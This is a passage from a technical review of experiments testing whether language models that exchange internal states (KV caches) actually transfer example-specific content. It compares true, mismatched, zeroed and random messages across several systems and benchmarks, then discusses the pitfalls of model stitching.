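| No private information | Give the sender irrelevant facts in the same format | A realistic form, without the answer |
| Moment-matched random | Draw random numbers with the true message's mean and variance in each layer | Simple statistics |
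| Zeroed | Set every entry to zero | Size and position |

The tests on ordinary benchmarks included the random message, and the tests with invented facts included the message without private information.

The pairing effect is the difference in accuracy between true and mismatched messages, which measures how much accuracy improves when the receiver gets the message for the right example. Mismatching only reassigns the messages among examples, so the receiver gets the same set of messages in both conditions. The average effective rank, like the average of any other statistic computed from each message alone, is therefore identical in both conditions and cannot explain a difference in accuracy.

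A mismatched message can also mislead the receiver, which makes the pairing effect larger than the benefit of the true message. The message without private information is a better baseline for that benefit. It also splits the total effect of the message in two:

true − zeroed = (true − no private information) + (no private information − zeroed)

The first bracket is the value of the private content, and the second is the value of receiving some realistic message. Comparing only the true and zeroed messages would combine these two values. Lowe and colleagues also warn against relying on zeroing because networks can fail on unfamiliar inputs even when the original messages contained nothing useful.

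Putting the private facts directly in the receiver's prompt confirms that it can do the task. Zhang and Emu also check the code. For example, replacing the mismatched message with the true one must reduce the measured effect to exactly zero.

### When only the sender has the facts

Cheng and colleagues ran this test on three published systems, with Qwen3-8B as the receiver. Each figure below averages three runs of 500 examples:

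| System | True | No private information | Mismatched | Zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LatentMAS | 100% | 24.3% | 11.1% | 1.8% |
| KVComm | 31.6% | 23.8% | 22.6% | 24.3% |
| Cache-to-Cache | 23.0% | 21.3% | 22.7% | 6.0% |

The receiver answered more than 99% of the questions correctly when it had the facts as text. Answers that the scoring program cannot read count as wrong, so scores can fall below the 25% expected from guessing.

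In LatentMAS, the receiver clearly used the content. Its accuracy was 100% in every run with the true message, and 23% to 25% when the sender had irrelevant facts. With mismatched messages, about 64% of its answers were correct for the other example, so it was following the wrong message. Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-14B and phi-4 also scored above 99% with true messages. Mistral-Nemo-12B reached only about 85%, but it answered nearly every question correctly when the facts were in its prompt, so some content was lost in the transfer. When the facts were written as short paragraphs, Qwen3-8B showed the same pattern, with 100% accuracy for true messages and less than 7% for every replacement.

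KVComm transferred some of the content. The true message beat every replacement in all three runs, but its advantage over the message without private information was only about a tenth of LatentMAS's. Cheng and colleagues had to adapt KVComm to Qwen3-8B. They used its attention-based rule to choose which 11 of the 36 layers to send, and they made that choice using examples of the same task, which should have helped KVComm.

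For Cache-to-Cache, they detected no transfer of example-specific content. The true message scored 2.0 and 0.6 points higher than the mismatched one in two runs and 1.8 points lower in the third. Zeroed messages scored low, so the fuser's output did affect the receiver, but a message from any example worked about equally well. They again found no clear difference when they repeated the test with facts in paragraphs. They did not run an equivalence test on this system, so a small effect remains possible.

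This result weakens the case for interpreting Cache-to-Cache's rise in effective rank as a sign of transferred knowledge. It does not directly refute that interpretation, because the two studies used different model pairs. Fu and colleagues measured rank with a much smaller receiver, while Cheng and colleagues tested the released fuser from Qwen2.5-7B to Qwen3-8B.

Wu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Draft-KV*, tested a released fuser with Qwen2.5-0.5B as the sender and that smaller receiver, Qwen3-0.6B. On MMLU-Redux, a corrected set of exam questions, fusion raised accuracy by 12.29 points over the receiver alone. Replacing the message with one from another question raised accuracy by another 0.47 points. On ARC-Challenge, fusion raised accuracy by 15.44 points, of which only 0.42 depended on having the right message. Nearly all of the improvement therefore came from the trained fuser or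 from receiving some message, not from what the sender computed about the question.

Wu and colleagues also trained new fusers for other pairs of models. Some had pairing effects of up to about 7 points, so the design does not rule out transfer. But most of these fusers made the receiver less accurate than it was alone, so their results are weak evidence of what a well-trained fuser could do.

### Large changes and important layers

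An increase in rank shows that a representation has changed, but a large change may have little effect on the answer. In *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, Li, Sen and colleagues (2026) compared the size of changes with their effect in four language models of up to 7 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on six datasets for sentiment classification, question answering and translation, and measured how much each layer's attention patterns and hidden states changed.

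To measure each connection's importance, they masked the key words in an input and recorded the model's activations. They then used gradients to estimate how much the model's preference for the correct output would fall if one connection between two components carried these activations instead of the original ones. As a check, they replaced the activations on the highest-scoring connections, which hurt performance much more than doing the same to random connections.

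Li, Sen and colleagues describe how much a layer changed and how important its connections were as "only weakly correlated". The hidden states changed most in roughly the last tenth of the layers, whereas importance was concentrated in a few, often different, layers that varied with the model and task.

These experiments concern fine-tuning, not messages between models, but they suggest that the layers where a message most alters the receiver's states may not be the ones that determine its answer. Zhang and Emu describe a direct test of this, in which a researcher starts with a mismatched message, restores the true entries in one part of it, such as a single layer, and measures how much of the correct answer's advantage returns.

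### When the receiver can answer alone

Developers usually test latent communication on benchmarks where every model sees the whole question. Cheng and colleagues repeated their LatentMAS test on three of these: GSM8K, ARC-Challenge and MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. They expected small pairing effects, so they needed to distinguish an effect near zero from one the test was too weak to detect.

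An equivalence test starts with a margin, the smallest effect that would matter. It then tests two hypotheses, that the true effect is at or above the positive margin and that it is at or below the negative margin. Both are rejected at the 5% level exactly when the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between those two limits. Cheng and colleagues set the margin at 2.8 percentage points before seeing the results, because LatentMAS reports an average gain of 2.8% over exchanging text.

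For Qwen3-8B on GSM8K, the pairing effects in five runs were +0.4, +1.0, −1.6, +0.6 and −0.4 points. Their mean is 0 and the standard error is 0.46. With five runs, a 90% interval extends 2.13 standard errors on either side of the mean, so it runs from −0.98 to +0.98, well inside the margin.

| Model and benchmark | True | Mismatched | Pairing effect | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K | 90.76% | 89.24% | +1.52 | +1.08 to +1.96 |
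| Qwen3-4B, ARC-Challenge | 88.28% | 88.08% | +0.20 | −1.19 to +1.59 |
| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | 93.68% | 93.68% | 0.00 | −0.98 to +0.98 |
| Qwen3-8B, ARC-Challenge | 96.60% | 96.96% | −0.36 | −1.08 to +0.36 |
| Qwen3-8B, MedQA | 75.20% | 74.80% | +0.40 | −1.34 to +2.14 |
| Qwen3-14B, GSM8K | 93.56% | 94.00% | −0.44 | −1.06 to +0.18 |
| Qwen3-14B, ARC-Challenge | 96.40% | 96.44% | −0.04 | −0.66 to +0.58 |

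All seven results pass the equivalence test, even after correction for multiple comparisons. Only Qwen3-4B on GSM8K benefits detectably from the right message, and the benefit is about half the equivalence margin. For Mistral-Nemo-12B, the pairing effects were −1.12 and −0.88 points, and the test did not establish equivalence after the correction.

The runs used the same 500 questions and differed only in the random sampling of the receiver's answers. The intervals therefore don't include variation between questions, although similar results across several benchmarks and models make this less of a concern.

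Accuracy fell below 2% in every run of the seven Qwen3 tests with moment-matched random caches, which have the same mean and variance as real ones. The receiver was therefore not ignoring the cache, and matching the mean and variance does not preserve the cache's function. The random caches should also have had a higher effective rank than the real ones, because independent random numbers spread their variance almost evenly over directions.

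### What the MedQA gain consists of

On MedQA, zeroing the message cost Qwen3-8B 14.7 points, which could look like strong evidence of communication. Cheng and colleagues added a condition with no message at all to find out where this difference came from:

| Condition | Accuracy | Change from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| True message | 75.2% | |
| Mismatched message | 74.8% | −0.4 |
| No message | 64.2% | −10.6 |
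| Zeroed message | 60.5% | −3.7 |

Only 0.4 of the 14.7 points depended on having the message for the right question. Another 10.6 came from receiving any real message, and 3.7 came from the block of zeros making the receiver perform worse.

Part of the benefit of a mismatched message may come from better-formatted answers. Without a message, the scoring program could not read 22% of the receiver's answers, compared with about 1% with the true message. Among readable answers, accuracy was higher without a message, at about 82% compared with 76%. A message could therefore raise the benchmark score by making more answers readable, without adding any medical knowledge. These figures don't prove that the message made the receiver's medical reasoning worse, because the questions that got readable answers without a message may have been easier.

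Messages can also lower accuracy. Qwen3-4B answered 95.6% of the ARC-Challenge questions correctly without a message and 88.3% with the true one.

### Effects that cancel out

Zhang and Emu tested LatentMAS on Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B at about the same time. They split the overall effect of a message into the effect of receiving one from another example and the additional effect of receiving the right one:

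| Model and benchmark | Overall effect | Message from another example | Right content | Sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K | −1.00 | −6.17 | +5.17 | 100 examples, 3 runs |
| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | +1.67 | +3.96 | −2.29 | 60 examples, 2 runs |
| Qwen3-4B, MATH-500 | +15.00 | +8.33 | +6.67 | 60 examples, 1 run |
| Qwen3-8B, MATH-500 | +10.00 | +8.13 | +1.88 | 40 examples, 1 run |

In the first row, the message seems to have almost no net effect because two larger effects nearly cancel out. Receiving a message disrupted the 4B model, but the right content made up for most of the loss. The confidence intervals for both effects exclude zero.

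The samples are very small, though. The overall effect of −1.00 point corresponds to three answers out of 300, and the 8B model's +1.67 points to two answers out of 120. Cheng and colleagues had 2,500 answers per condition and found much smaller pairing effects on GSM8K, +1.52 points for the 4B model and 0.00 for the 8B model. The studies also used different questions, so their results need not match exactly. Zhang and Emu did not establish equivalence within their 1-point margin for any comparison on GSM8K or MATH-500.

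They also tested whether the benefit required a separate sender by having the receiver generate its own latent message with the same amount of computation. On GSM8K, the 4B receiver scored 2.00 points higher with its own message than with the sender's, although the confidence interval includes zero. The right content can therefore help even if the receiver could have produced an equally good message itself.

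Changing the receiver's predictions does not necessarily improve them. In some GSM8K and ARC-Challenge runs, changing the message strongly affected the probabilities for the first word of the answer without improving overall accuracy. On MATH-500, accuracy rose in some runs where those probabilities barely changed.

### Training the receiver to listen

LatentMAS uses models without further training. Interlat trains the receiver to distinguish the right message from one belonging to another task, and rewards it for giving different output probabilities for the two. Du and colleagues tested the result on ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks, with a receiver based on Qwen2.5-7B:

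| Message | Success on familiar tasks | Success on new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| True | 70.48% | 65.42% |
| From another task | 61.43% | 61.94% |
| None | 62.14% | 62.19% |
| Randomly rotated | 57.86% | 63.68% |
| Random, with matching mean and covariance | 65.71% | 64.93% |

Swapping the message removed its benefit, so the receiver used task-specific content. This shows that a receiver can be trained to use latent messages, but not that receivers do so by default. When Du and colleagues left out the training reward for distinguishing messages, success with the true message fell to 58.81% on familiar tasks.

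Rotating the messages preserves their spectrum and therefore their effective rank, yet it lowered success on familiar tasks by more than 12 points. The loss was only about 2 points with a smaller receiver based on Qwen2.5-0.5B. Random messages with matching mean and covariance did better than swapped ones in both columns of the table, so the results do not always support Du and colleagues' claim that destroying the detailed structure of messages hurts more than swapping them.

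Draft-KV addresses what Wu and colleagues call the information-use gap, in which communication raises accuracy although the receiver gains little from the content. The sender writes a draft answer, and the system transmits the draft's keys and values instead of the question's. Two linear maps per layer convert them for the receiver, which reads them through an extra attention branch. Both language models stay frozen. Training starts with reconstructing text from messages and then moves to answering questions, with a penalty if a mismatched message is much worse than no message.

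With Qwen3-8B as the sender and Qwen2.5-0.5B as the receiver, accuracy on MMLU-Redux was 78.04% with the right message, 36.40% with a mismatched one and 37.45% with none, so nearly all of the gain depended on the message's content. The sender alone scored 75.04%, and the receiver scored 72.05% when given the same draft as text.

In a test with Qwen3-1.7B as the sender, transmitting the states from the question instead of those from the sender's draft reduced the pairing effect on ARC-Challenge from 45.90 points to 0.17. Accuracy was still almost 10 points above the receiver's own, so the transfer again improved accuracy without the receiver using its content, this time within the same system. Because the draft ends with the sender's chosen answer, a large pairing effect does not show that the receiver used the sender's reasoning as well as its answer.

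The pairing effect can also exaggerate the benefit of the message. On HotpotQA, Wu and colleagues divided the evidence for each question between the two models. The receiver scored 42.48% with the right message, 15.05% with a mismatched one and 32.28% with none. The pairing effect is 27.43 points, but the right message improved on the receiver alone by only 10.20 points. The other 17.23 points are the drop caused by the mismatched message.

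### Model stitching

Adapters between models resemble the small trained layers used in model stitching, which convert states from network A's early layers into inputs for network B's late layers. Both networks stay frozen, and researchers usually train the layer between them to make the combined network perform B's task.

*Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (2021) describes stitching as a measure of functional similarity, whereas CKA measures geometric similarity. Unlike CKA, stitching involves the receiving network's computation. High accuracy shows that B can work with the converted states, but not that A and B represent the same things.

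Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, stitched together networks trained for different tasks and types of data. They even successfully stitched clustered random noise into image classifiers trained on handwritten digits or photographs. This can work if each cluster corresponds to one class. The trained layer only has to map one cluster to a state that B classifies as a 7, and another to a state that B classifies as a 3. The noise then identifies the class without representing anything about a digit's shape.

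The trained layer can also produce states that B would never produce itself. Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, found that stitching small image networks could give high accuracy even between layers at very different depths, provided that A's layer came later in its network than B's. They suggest that the stitching layer finds other states that lead to similar outputs instead of reproducing B's usual ones. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) confirms that stitching trained on task performance can produce highly unusual states that still give good results, and that it can fail to identify which layers correspond.

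One remedy is to train the stitching layer to reproduce B's own states for the same inputs, and to measure task accuracy only afterwards. For a linear layer, this is an ordinary least-squares problem, as Klabunde and colleagues note. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* recommends this direct matching as a compromise between geometric and functional measures. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) addresses another limitation, which is that standard stitching tests only how the converted states affect B's output. It proposes a measure that also accounts for how the networks' inputs relate to their states.

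Latent communication aims to get information to the receiver, not to imitate its states, so unusual states are not a problem in themselves. The greater risk is that an adapter learns the task from its training data and improves the answers without the sender's help. Giving the receiver a mismatched message from a new question can reveal this, because the answers would still improve. Facts that researchers invent after training are a stricter test, because the adapter cannot have learned them.
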